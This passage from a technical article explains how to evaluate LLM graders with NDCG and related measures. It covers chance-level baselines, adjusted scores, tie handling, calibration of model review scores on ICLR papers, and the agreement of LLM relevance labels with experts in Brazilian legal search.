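|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Wang and colleagues argue that NDCG can distinguish good rankers from bad ones even though every ranker's score eventually approaches 1, because the order of the scores persists as the gap between them closes. They call this property consistent distinguishability. Two rankers differ substantially if an item at a given percentile of one ranking is more or less likely to be good than an item at the same percentile of the other. Under a mild smoothness condition, one of two such rankers will score higher on every sufficiently long list,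 with probability approaching 1.

This works because the random variation in the two rankers' scores shrinks faster than the gap between their expected scores as the number of items, n, grows. The gap shrinks like a power of 1/log(n), while the variation shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/n, so the variation soon becomes much smaller than the gap. Between a thousand items and a million, for instance, 1/log(n) halves, but one over the cube root of n falls by a factor of ten.

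They also tested the theory on real search data, using 40 popular queries with 5,000 documents each. They labelled the documents by how often users had clicked on them, then compared two trained rankers with one that assigned random scores. The three NDCG curves ran very close together and seemed to approach the same limit, but an enlarged graph showed the trained rankers clearly separated from the random one. When the researchers replaced the logarithmic discount with one that halves at every position, the random ranker scored about as well as the trained ones. Only the first few documents count under such a steep discount, so the result depends largely on luck.

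The theorem therefore supports using NDCG to decide which of two graders is better, given enough items, but not reading the score as a percentage of a perfect result. On the million-item list in the table, a random ordering would score 0.94.

If the cutoff k is a fixed share of the list, such as the first fifth, NDCG@k converges to different limits for good and bad rankers. In the half-good example with k set to half the list, NDCG@k approaches the share of good items in the grader's first half, which is 0.5 for a random ordering. If k stays at five as the list grows, NDCG@5 does not converge, because five places are too few for chance to average out. Wang and colleagues suggest letting k grow with the list. A researcher who needs k = 5, perhaps because a newsletter has five slots, can instead average over many lists.

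### Subtracting the random score

Since the chance level is easy to calculate, a researcher can also build it into the measure. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the results of biology experiments. Each experiment is a CRISPR screen, in which scientists alter thousands of genes in cells, typically one gene per cell, and measure how each change affects something such as survival or drug resistance. The model reads a description of the experiment and lists the 100 genes it expects to have the strongest effects.

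The gains in *AssayBench* come from laboratory measurements rather than human ratings. A gene that passed the experiment's test for a real effect (a "hit") gets a score based on the strength of the evidence. Other genes get 0, except in some screens, where genes with the opposite effect get negative scores. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well models agree with people, but the same scoring problem arises with human ratings.

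The problem is that some screens are much easier than others. The benchmark has 1,920 entries, with an average of about 13,800 genes each, and the share of hits varies. With the benchmark's percentile-based scores, a random list would have an NDCG@100 of about 0.01 if 1% of the genes were hits and about 0.18 if 20% were. To put the screens on a common footing, De Brouwer and colleagues use

adjusted NDCG@k = (NDCG@k − random NDCG@k) / (1 − random NDCG@k)

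where the random NDCG comes from the formula derived above. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random orderings average 0. The idea is older than the benchmark: *Compound virtual screening by learning-to-rank with gradient boosting decision tree* (2022), a study of drug candidates, used an equivalent formula.

Here is what the adjustment does to the three graders of the ten articles.

| | NDCG@5, raw gains | Adjusted | NDCG@5, exponential gains | Adjusted |
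|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Grader B | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Grader C | 0.688 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

With raw gains, C's score is only 18% of the way from a random ordering's score to a perfect one. C scores nearly the same under the two kinds of gain, 0.69 and 0.68, but the second score is a larger improvement over a random ordering, which scores much lower under that kind of gain.

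With raw gains, the adjusted score also doesn't depend on where the scale starts. Adding a point to every human score adds the same amount to the grader's DCG, the random DCG and the ideal DCG, so it cancels out. A scale from 1 to 6 therefore gives the same adjusted scores as one from 0 to 5. The choice between raw and exponential gains still matters, as the table shows.

Adjusted scores look low to anyone used to plain NDCG. On the *AssayBench* test set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.147. De Brouwer and colleagues estimated the achievable score by using one run of an experiment to predict a repeat of it. These predictions scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro but still far below 1, so the achievable score matters as much as the random baseline when interpreting an adjusted score.

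Random ordering is also very easy to beat. A simple baseline in *AssayBench* ignores the details of the experiment and lists the genes that were most often hits in earlier screens of the same broad type. It scored 0.133, not far behind the best models. Someone testing a news grader could similarly rank the articles by length. If that ranking scores nearly as well as the grader, beating chance is not much of an achievement.

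The main text of *AssayBench* allows negative scores for rankings that are worse than random, but its appendix sets them to 0. Random orderings then average above 0, because there are no negative scores to offset the positive ones. With this cutoff, a random grader would average roughly 0.15 on the ten articles. A researcher who averages over many lists should keep the negative values.

Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, had earlier made a more general case for using both bounds. They point out that NDCG divides by an upper limit that is specific to each query but treats the lower limit as 0 for all of them. They propose the random score as a better lower limit, since any reasonable ranker should at least match it, and they offer two formulas:

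- The first multiplies NDCG by DCG / (DCG + random DCG). It stays between 0 and 1, but a random score doesn't map to 0 and a perfect one doesn't map to 1. On the ten articles, a perfect ranking gets 0.62.
- The second is the same as the *AssayBench* formula for rankings that beat chance. For rankings that do worse, it divides the shortfall by the random DCG instead, so that a list with no gain at all scores −1.

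The second is easier to interpret. Another option is to subtract the lowest possible score, as *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) does. Scores then cover the full range from 0 to 1, but a random ordering scores well above 0, and would get 0.50 for NDCG@10 on the ten articles.

Adjusting NDCG for the random score can change how it orders ranking methods. Karmaker and Feng calculated the random NDCG for 10,000 web queries and found that it varied widely, reaching 0.5 to 0.6 for some. When they compared eight ranking methods on all 10,000 queries, NDCG and both adjusted versions put the methods in the same order. But on the 1,000 queries where the methods barely beat chance, Kendall's tau between the orders given by NDCG and by the second formula was 0.85, and the two measures disagreed about statistical significance in 46 of 140 comparisons. On a smaller collection,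 the order changed even when all the queries were included (tau 0.785).

Some of those queries are hard because almost no documents are relevant, and others are easy because nearly every document is, as often happens when an earlier filter has removed the bad ones. The adjustment is most useful on filtered lists, such as a shortlist of applications, and LLM graders commonly work on these. On a single list, it never changes which grader scores highest, because it applies the same subtraction and the same division to every grader's score.

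### Averaging over lists of unequal size

With several lists, any kind of normalising can change the winner. Jeunen and colleagues proved that averaged NDCG can reverse an order given by averaged DCG, as the second day's news in the earlier example showed. To illustrate their objection, suppose one list has many good items and an ideal DCG of 10, while another has few and an ideal DCG of 1.

| | First list: DCG (ideal 10) | Second list: DCG (ideal 1) | Average DCG | Average NDCG |
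|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 9 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 0.70 |
| Grader Q | 8 | 0.9 | 4.45 | 0.85 |

P has more total value, but Q has the higher average NDCG because dividing by the ideal DCG makes a point of gain on the second list count ten times as much as a point on the first. P's lead of 1 point on the first list becomes an NDCG lead of 0.1, while Q's lead of 0.4 points on the second remains 0.4.

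If DCG is a good estimate of what users get from each list, that reweighting is a mistake, possibly a large one. Jeunen and colleagues ran a week-long experiment with more than 40 million users of their video platform. On one feed, the existing system's daily DCG correlated at 0.98 with explicit signs of approval, such as likes, while its NDCG correlated at −0.91. They suggest that long sessions explain the negative sign. A session with ten liked videos among 1,000 adds more DCG than a session with one liked video among two, but its order is probably further from ideal, so its NDCG is lower. They add that this result alone doesn't make NDCG useless for comparing two systems.

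A researcher can get a maximum of 1 without changing the graders' order by adding up the DCG over all the lists and dividing once by the total of the ideal DCGs. P then scores 9.5/11, or 0.86, and Q scores 8.9/11, or 0.81. Every grader's total has the same denominator, so the grader with the most DCG always wins. Jeunen and colleagues describe this as normalising afterwards, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) defines the same quantity as "micro-nDCG". Jeunen and colleagues prefer to avoid even this version, because the ideal DCG requires knowing the true quality of every item, which recommendation platforms rarely know. Studies with a human consensus have an estimate of that quality.

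Subtracting the chance level reweights the lists again, so it doesn't settle the comparison between P and Q. Suppose random orderings average a DCG of 8.5 on the first list, where most items are good, and 0.3 on the second. P's adjusted scores are then 0.33 and 0.29, and Q's are −0.33 and 0.86. P leads again, averaging 0.31 to Q's 0.26. The adjustment gives extra weight to lists where a random ordering scores close to a perfect one, and small differences on those lists may be mostly noise in the human scores.

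The same issue arises in averages over whole test collections. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compares systems on 35 test sets from six families, and it reports two averages of NDCG@10 because they rank the systems differently. The first weights every set equally, so a family with 12 sets counts six times as much as a family with two, while the second weights every family equally.

Normalising still helps when scores are averaged across lists. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) notes that the range of DCG depends on the labels in each list, so one list full of excellent items can dominate an average of raw DCG. Normalising prevents this, which suits a funder that has to choose winners even in weak calls, or the broadcaster that has to publish even on days with poor news. Raw DCG is better for estimating the total value that readers or users receive.

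## Conference papers: high NDCG, very different top-20 lists

In Huang and Zhou's study of conference papers, NDCG and precision seem to contradict each other. Across six combinations of method and input, NDCG over the full list varies only from 0.906 to 0.933, but the share of good papers in the top 20 ranges from 0% to 70%. Part of the contrast comes from NDCG's high chance level, and part from how the researchers' software handled tied scores.

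### Five ways to grade 232 papers

The researchers chose 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, which makes its reviewers' scores public. To cover the whole range of quality, they took 30 papers from each score bin from 2 to 8 and every available paper from the extreme bins (7 papers at 1, 13 at 9 and 2 at 10). A paper counts as good if its mean reviewer score is at least 6. Of the 232 papers, 92 (39.7%) meet this threshold.

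GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, scored each paper alone (direct rating), alongside three similar papers from the previous year's conference (anchor rating), and in a set of five (group rating). It also compared papers in pairs, with 1,160 random pairs for Elo and eight rounds for the Swiss tournament. The researchers rescaled the Elo and Swiss ratings so that the lowest paper got a 1 and the highest a 10.

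They also varied what the model read, giving it either the title and abstract alone or those plus a model-written summary of the full paper. One kind of summary, the "objective" one, had separate headings for background, method, results and limitations. Titles and abstracts alone gave a higher rank correlation under every method. The summaries lost a lot of detail, though, so reading the full papers may still help.

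| Method and input | Spearman's rho | NDCG@10 | NDCG@20 | NDCG, all papers | Good papers in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, objective summary | 0.320 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.933 | 70% |
| Elo, abstract | 0.410 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.930 | 55% |
| Direct, abstract | 0.422 | 0.669 | 0.691 | 0.926 | 0% |
| Anchor, abstract | 0.369 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.922 | 35% |
| Direct, objective summary | 0.310 | 0.665 | 0.661 | 0.918 | 5% |
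| Swiss, abstract | 0.080 | 0.662 | 0.650 | 0.906 | 30% |

Group rating is not among the six, but with abstracts its rho was 0.388, close to theirs. Unlike the others, Swiss ranks papers in an order almost unrelated to the reviewers', yet its NDCG over all papers is above 0.9.

### What remains after subtracting chance

Huang and Zhou don't report a chance level for NDCG, but it can be estimated from the number of papers in each score bin, using the bin's whole number as each paper's human score. At k = 20, the mean gain is 5.15, the discounts add up to 7.04 and the ideal DCG is 63.8, so a random ordering has an average NDCG of 5.15 × 7.04 / 63.8, or 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.55 at k = 10 and 0.89 over the full list. Even listing the papers from worst to best would give about 0.78 over the full list.

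The next table shows how far each method gets from a random ordering (0) to a perfect one (1), based on these estimates.

| Method and input | Adjusted NDCG@10 | Adjusted NDCG@20 | Adjusted NDCG, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, objective summary | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Elo, abstract | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Direct, abstract | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Anchor, abstract | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Direct, objective summary | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
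| Swiss, abstract | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The six methods no longer look interchangeable. Over the full list, the best one covers 40% of the distance and Swiss covers 15%.

Even that 15% may be luck. The NDCG of a random ordering has a standard deviation of about 0.012 over the full list, 0.06 at k = 20 and 0.08 at k = 10. Swiss is about 1.4 standard deviations above chance at all three cutoffs, and roughly one random ordering in twelve would do as well. The 95% confidence interval for its rank correlation, −0.05 to 0.21, also includes zero. Elo with objective summaries is more than three standard deviations above chance at k = 20 and over the full list, so luck is a poor explanation for its score.

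That method has the highest NDCG at every cutoff and the most good papers in its top 20, but it is fourth by rank correlation (rho). It seems to rank papers most accurately near the top of the list, and rho gives those positions no extra weight. The evidence is weak, however, because each Elo result comes from a single run and the difference between 70% and 55% is three papers.

Another study of ICLR 2025 shows the same pattern. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods on 634 papers. One method was their own model, trained to compare papers in pairs. NDCG over all the papers ranged only from 0.943 to 0.968, while average precision at 20 ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. Average precision at 20 is the sum of the precision at each top-20 position that holds a paper above the acceptance line, divided by 20.

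The comparison model and DeepReview-14B, an earlier model trained to write reviews, had nearly the same rank correlation (0.41 and 0.40), but their average precision was 0.71 and 0.15. Rank correlation and full-list NDCG would be little help in choosing between them for a shortlist of 20 papers. Some of the gap in average precision could come from ties, because models that score one paper at a time often give many papers the same score.

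### Why direct rating found no good papers

Direct rating with abstracts has the highest rank correlation of the six, but its top 20 contains no good papers. Twenty papers chosen at random would include about eight good ones, with roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of including none. To do this badly, a grader would have to systematically rank good papers too low, which doesn't fit with its positive rank correlation.

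The top-20 lists differ because many of the model's scores are tied. GPT-4o-mini used only five different scores for the 232 papers and gave its highest score to 87 of them. All 20 places in its list went to papers from this group, and since their scores were identical, the way the sorting software ordered ties determined which 20 were included.

Huang and Zhou used a stable sort, which leaves tied items in their input order. They also mention that their data file listed the papers by human score, and the correlation they give implies that the lowest scores came first. If the sort ran on this file, it filled the top 20 with the tied papers that reviewers liked least. The tied group contains 53 good papers and 34 others, so there were enough weak papers to fill all 20 places. If the file had listed the best papers first, the same model scores would have given a precision of 100%.

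When the researchers broke the ties at random 2,000 times, direct rating's precision averaged 61%, compared with 55% for Elo with the same abstracts and 70% for Elo with objective summaries. A single random draw would vary by about 10 percentage points either way, so these gaps are not large.

Several other figures in the precision column have the same weakness. Anchor rating put 94% of its scores between 6 and 8. An eight-round Swiss tournament can produce at most 17 different scores. Without draws, about eight papers would win at least seven rounds and about 25 more would win six, so 20th place would fall inside a tied group. Elo ratings are much finer, and no two papers tied when the researchers later ran Elo on every submission, so the two Elo figures are the only ones in the column that readers can accept more or less as reported.

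The file's order also hurt group rating. The first version took its groups of five from consecutive rows, so the model had to distinguish between papers that reviewers had scored almost the same. After the researchers shuffled the papers, rho rose from 0.155 to between 0.278 and 0.343 in three runs. Shuffling the file at the start would have avoided this problem and made the zero very unlikely.

The problem did not affect NDCG. If direct rating's top 20 had contained only papers with human scores below 6, its NDCG@20 could not have exceeded about 0.66, but the published figure is 0.691. The NDCG and precision columns must therefore describe different top-20 lists.

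Huang and Zhou calculated NDCG with *ndcg_score* from the Python library scikit-learn. By default, this function averages over tied items. In an example from its documentation, five items have true scores of 10, 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the predicted scores tie the first and last items for first place. NDCG@1 is 0.75, the average of 10/10 and 5/10. Setting *ignore_ties* to true gives 0.5 instead, but according to the documentation, this setting produces wrong results when there are ties.

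Direct rating's published scores are consistent with this default. Its NDCG values at 10 and at 20 both imply a mean human score of about 6.26 for the papers in the top places, which is what we would expect if the software gave each place the average gain of the 87 tied papers.

### How to score a ranking with ties

The averaging method comes from *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008). They found that choosing a different valid ordering of the same tied results could change which scoring function came out ahead. Averaging over all valid orderings removes this arbitrariness. There are far too many orderings to list, but they showed that simple formulas give exactly the same average.

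For precision, the only tied group that needs special treatment is the one that the cutoff splits:

expected precision@k = (good items ranked above the tied group + places left × share of good items in the tied group) / k

For direct rating, no papers rank above the tied group, so tied papers fill all 20 places and the expected precision is (0 + 20 × 53/87) / 20, or 0.61. This matches the average of the 2,000 random draws.

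For DCG, each position in a tied group gets the group's mean gain, multiplied by the usual discount. The ideal DCG stays the same.

The choice can matter a lot on a short list, as in the earlier example of ten news articles. Suppose a grader scores articles a and b 5, c to h 4, and i and j 3. Articles a and b take the first two places in the top five, and the other three must be filled from the six articles tied at 4.

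| Treatment of the tie | Top-five overlap | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible order of the tied articles | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Average over all orders | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Best possible order of the tied articles | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the file is in alphabetical order, a stable sort would give this grader a perfect score on both measures, because the letters happen to follow the editors' order. Breaking the tie differently changes overlap more than NDCG, because three of the five places counted in overlap depend on the tie, while the tied articles have fairly similar gains and their positions carry less weight in NDCG.

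Ties can also make a poor scoring method look good. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of product recommendations in which each list contains one correct product and 30 random ones. The software stored the correct product first, so a stable sort ranked it above any product with the same score. A crude score based on three product attributes then had an NDCG@10 of 0.85. When the researchers instead broke ties by an arbitrary code calculated from the user and product IDs, the NDCG@10 fell to 0.17.

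They compared four treatments of the same scores:

| Treatment | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Keep the order of the file | 0.847 |
| Break ties by one arbitrary but fixed code | 0.170 |
| Average over 100 such codes | 0.169 |
| Exact average over all tied orders | 0.169 |

The last three agree closely because the researchers averaged over 30,000 lists. On a single list, the result from one arbitrary code depends on chance as much as the result from one random draw, so the exact average is the better choice for a study like Huang and Zhou's. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting how often a tied group crosses the cutoff and shuffling the input to check that the result doesn't change.

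Another option is to report results only at cutoffs where a tied group ends. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) lists this among the standard remedies. For direct rating, that would mean reporting precision for the top 87 papers. This precision is also 61%, and calculating it requires no tie-breaking.

These remedies make the measurement fair, but a conference that has to choose 20 of the 87 papers still needs finer scores from the grader. A longer scale may not be enough. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied. When asked to compare two tied responses directly, the same model nearly always chose one. Its choice matched the reference preference 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart responses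 that it had given the same score.

Averaging several runs also breaks ties. Huang and Zhou found that rho rose from 0.396 to 0.482 when they averaged five direct ratings per paper, compared with 0.410 for Elo with the same number of calls.

Newer models still give mostly the same few scores. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested models that rate research ideas and found that those limited to whole numbers often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40% to 60% of pairs. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Jizhou Guo (2026) used twenty models released in 2026 to review submissions to ICLR 2027, which uses a scale from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews.

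Jizhou Guo also asked each model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions. He tested two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on papers from the previous year whose decisions were known. He measured AUC, the chance that an accepted paper gets a higher score than a rejected one, with ties counting as half. The models' ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as chance, but their percentiles had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. If a grader seems unable to rank papers, the problem may only be that its rating scale is too coarse, and asking for a percentile takes little extra effort.

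### Good ordering with a bad threshold

Direct rating also scores too generously for a fixed threshold, as grader B did in the news example. It lacks calibration, the match between the level of a grader's scores and the level of the human scores.

GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings averaged 2.1 points higher than the reviewers' scores, and 97% of the model's direct ratings were between 6 and 8. All three reviewers gave one paper a 1, but the model gave it a 7. The model also gave that paper a 7 in anchor rating, even though the three reference papers in the prompt averaged only 3.7.

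With a cutoff of 6, direct rating therefore accepts almost every paper. It flagged only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo flagged 66.4%. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of papers.

| Method (abstracts) and cutoff | Weak papers rejected, of 140 | Good papers accepted, of 92 | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, cutoff 6 | 6 | 92 | 42.2% | 0.034 |
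| Elo, cutoff 6 | 93 | 56 | 64.2% | 0.267 |
| Reject every paper | 140 | 0 | 60.3% | 0 |

A conference could not detect this from the ordering measures, because the two methods have almost the same NDCG@20 (0.691 and 0.693) and AUC (0.682 and 0.672).

These results seem to favour Elo, but they don't show whether Elo judges papers better or only produces scores that suit a cutoff of 6. To find out, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cutoff, chosen to reject about the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Moving the cutoff doesn't change the order of the papers, so any improvement comes from where the scores fall relative to the cutoff.

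On the 232 papers, the matched cutoff for direct rating accepts only the 87 papers tied for the highest score, the same group that gave direct rating a top-20 precision of zero. It accepts 53 of the 92 good papers and rejects 106 of the 140 weak ones, for an accuracy of 68.5%. Kappa rises from 0.034 to 0.336, the highest of any combination of model and method that the researchers tested with abstracts. Elo's kappa falls from 0.267 to 0.225.

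The researchers then repeated the test for three methods on all ICLR 2025 submissions with scores. They graded 11,513 papers and evaluated decisions on the 8,655 that were not withdrawn. For direct rating, they averaged three runs.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Kappa, cutoff 6 | Kappa, matched cutoff | Accuracy, matched cutoff | Model calls per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.112 | 57.7% | 3 |
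| Elo | 0.142 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 55.6% | 12.5 |
| Swiss | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 55.6% | 7 |
| Reject every paper | – | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 0 |

Direct rating again moves from last to first, using about a quarter as many calls as Elo. Its lead over Elo is small, but the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Elo's earlier advantage came from where its scores fell on the scale. This was partly because the researchers had stretched Elo's ratings to run from 1 to 10, which pulls scores toward the middle regardless of how well the model compares papers.

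None of the three methods is good enough to make decisions alone. At the matched cutoffs, all three are less accurate than rejecting every paper. Replacing the score cutoff with the conference's recorded decisions changes little, although direct rating is then 0.3 percentage points more accurate than rejecting every paper.

Agreement is also much lower here than on the 232 papers. Elo's kappa at a cutoff of 6 falls from 0.267 to 0.076, even though the share of good papers is almost the same (39.7% and 40.5%). The two samples differ in how spread out their scores are. The smaller one has many clearly strong or clearly weak papers, while 61% of all submissions have a mean score of at least 5 but below 7, near the cutoff. Huang and Zhou recommend measuring agreement on papers that resemble the ones the grader will screen. This applies to NDCG too, because its chance level also changes with the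 spread of scores.

The matched cutoff is a diagnostic because setting it requires knowing what share of papers the reviewers would reject. A conference could estimate that share from earlier years or from a sample of papers that people have already scored. Averaging repeated ratings can't replace the matched cutoff, because it reduces random noise but not the inflation. Averaging five direct ratings improved the ordering, but kappa was still about 0.05 with a cutoff of 6.

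Subtracting two points from every grader's scores would not work either, because inflation varies by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found mean scores for ICLR 2026 papers of 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from a GPT model, and 7.9 from both Llama and Qwen. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also found that most models score papers too high, but GPT-5.4 scored ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points lower than human reviewers did.

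Inflation can also change between versions of the same product. In Jizhou Guo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave accepting scores to 82% of the papers in the main sample. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave them to 12%, while 31% of the human reviews favored acceptance. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap. On another 57 papers, the two versions' accept rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentile rankings had a correlation of 0.73. A conference that had set its threshold using the older version would have had to reset it seven months later, even though the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly.

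## Legal and web search: using grader labels to rank search systems

The grader in the conference study ranked the papers directly. In search research, a grader usually replaces the people who label documents, and researchers test whether its labels produce the same ranking of search systems as human labels do.

### Reading Kendall's tau

Suppose four systems have average NDCG@10 scores of 0.39, 0.37, 0.31 and 0.24 under the human labels and 0.58, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.47 under the grader's. All four scores are about 0.2 higher under the grader's labels, which doesn't affect tau. But the first two systems swap places, so five of the six pairs keep their order and one is reversed, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

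With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, and each swapped pair lowers tau by 0.019. A tau of 0.90 means about five pairs have swapped, and 0.80 means ten or eleven. Many studies follow a convention from the search researcher Ellen Voorhees, who treats two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. She reasons that rankings based on different people's labels usually agree about that closely, so a finer comparison isn't possible. She considers differences noticeable when tau is below 0.8.

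### Brazilian legal documents

Fernandes and colleagues ran this test on *NormasTCU*, a collection they published in August 2026. It contains 14,469 rules and administrative acts from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, and 46 queries adapted from common searches on the court's website. For each query, they collected 20 promising documents, some of them by hand. They then removed private documents and added seven that the experts suggested, which left 812 query-document pairs.

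Four of the court's auditors independently labelled the pairs from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (relevant), and the researchers used the rounded average as the combined label. If an auditor declined to judge a document, the researchers averaged the remaining labels.

The experts often disagreed. They were unanimous on 54% of the pairs, but on 18% at least one expert gave a 0 and another gave a 2. Some queries were ambiguous. "Rules of procedure", for example, could refer to the court's own rules or to those of its training institute, and the experts were not told what the searcher wanted.

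The researchers then had three models label the same pairs: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model. They ran each model with two prompts, one asking only for a label and one asking for a short reason before the label, for a total of six graders.

The six graders' labels did not match the experts' well. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize a two-step disagreement more than a one-step disagreement, ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 between a grader and an expert, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 between two experts. All six graders also tended to rate documents as more relevant than the experts did. The experts unanimously labeled 360 documents irrelevant, but GPT-5 mini labeled only about half of them irrelevant.

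The rankings of the 15 search systems agreed much better. The next table shows each grader's average error on the 0-to-2 scale, the number of documents it labelled above 0, and the tau between its ranking of the systems and the experts' combined ranking. The experts' combined labels were above 0 for 299 documents. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first relevant document.

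| Grader | Average error | Documents above 0 | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 | NDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, label only | +0.08 | 392 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | +0.18 | 415 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini, label only | +0.47 | 597 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini, reason first | +0.45 | 596 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
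| Sabiazinho-4, label only | +0.47 | 522 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | +0.52 | 603 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Four of the six graders reach Voorhees's threshold of 0.9 for NDCG@10, and four reach it for MRR, but none does for precision or recall. The difference is only a few pairs of systems. A tau of 0.92 means about four of the 105 pairs are swapped, and the precision results mean between seven and eleven are.

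To see how much tau depended on the choice of queries, the researchers resampled the 46 queries 10,000 times and calculated 90% confidence intervals. Most of the intervals extend below 0.9. The exceptions are all four GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 graders on MRR, and DeepSeek with reasons on NDCG@10. The 15 systems are also less varied than they might seem, because eight are versions of BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with different settings or document fields.

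Better labels did not always produce a better ranking of search systems. DeepSeek with the label-only prompt had the smallest average error but the lowest tau for NDCG@10. Asking for a reason hardly changed the size of the errors, but it raised tau for NDCG@10 with two of the three models. A researcher choosing a grader to rank search systems should test the rankings directly rather than rely on kappa.

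### Why precision and recall did worse

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that generous labels may explain the weaker results for precision. Precision treats each document as either relevant or irrelevant, and this study counts any label above 0 as relevant. GPT-5 mini's labels double the number of relevant documents, from about 6.5 per query to 13.

Differences between the grader's labels and the experts' could change how search systems rank. For example, systems X and Y might each return five documents for the same query. The grader's labels match the experts' for X's documents, but the grader gives two of Y's documents a 1 instead of the experts' 0 because they cover a related subject.

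| Position | X: experts | X: grader | Y: experts | Y: grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| DCG@5 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 2.63 | 3.56 |

Y moves ahead of X on precision but stays behind on DCG, and therefore on NDCG, because both systems have the same ideal list. Precision counts a barely relevant document as much as an excellent one, while DCG gives the barely relevant document half the gain and discounts it further for its low position.

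The reversal happens only because the grader inflates Y's labels more than X's. If it had also raised the labels of X's last two documents to 1, precision would be 1.0 for X and 0.8 for Y, and the order would be correct.

The study's results don't support generosity as the main explanation. The most generous grader, Sabiazinho-4 with reasons, has the highest tau for precision, while DeepSeek with the label-only prompt has almost no average bias but a slightly lower tau. MRR also requires a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant documents, and the four most generous graders do best on it. Six graders are too few to rule out an effect, but the amount of inflation doesn't predict how well a grader ranks the systems.

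A grader that inflates labels unevenly could still favour some search systems over others. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on passages from TREC, the search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher label than people did and 5% to 12% a lower one. The higher labels usually marked irrelevant passages as marginally or moderately relevant. Shortening a passage also tended to lower its label, even when the meaning stayed the same, so such a grader could favour search systems that return longer passages.

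The effect of these errors also depends on where the cut is. TREC's web-search evaluations use labels from 0 to 3 and normally count only 2 and 3 as relevant, so raising a passage from 0 to 1 doesn't affect precision. In *NormasTCU*, if the cut were moved up to 2, DeepSeek's label-only grader would mark 155 documents as relevant, almost the same as the experts' 154. But each query would then have only about three relevant documents, which creates another problem.

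With so few relevant documents, precision can barely separate the systems. It is measured on each system's top ten documents for 46 queries, or 460 in total, so multiplying a system's published precision by 460 gives the number of relevant documents it found. The 15 systems found between 63 and 88, with several ties, including one for first place. The bottom three found 65, 64 and 63, so changing one or two labels could reorder them. NDCG also uses the grades and positions of the documents, so exact ties are rarer.

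With recall at 10, one relevant document accounts for half the score on a query with two relevant documents and a twentieth on a query with 20. A few labels on queries with few relevant documents can therefore change a system's average considerably.

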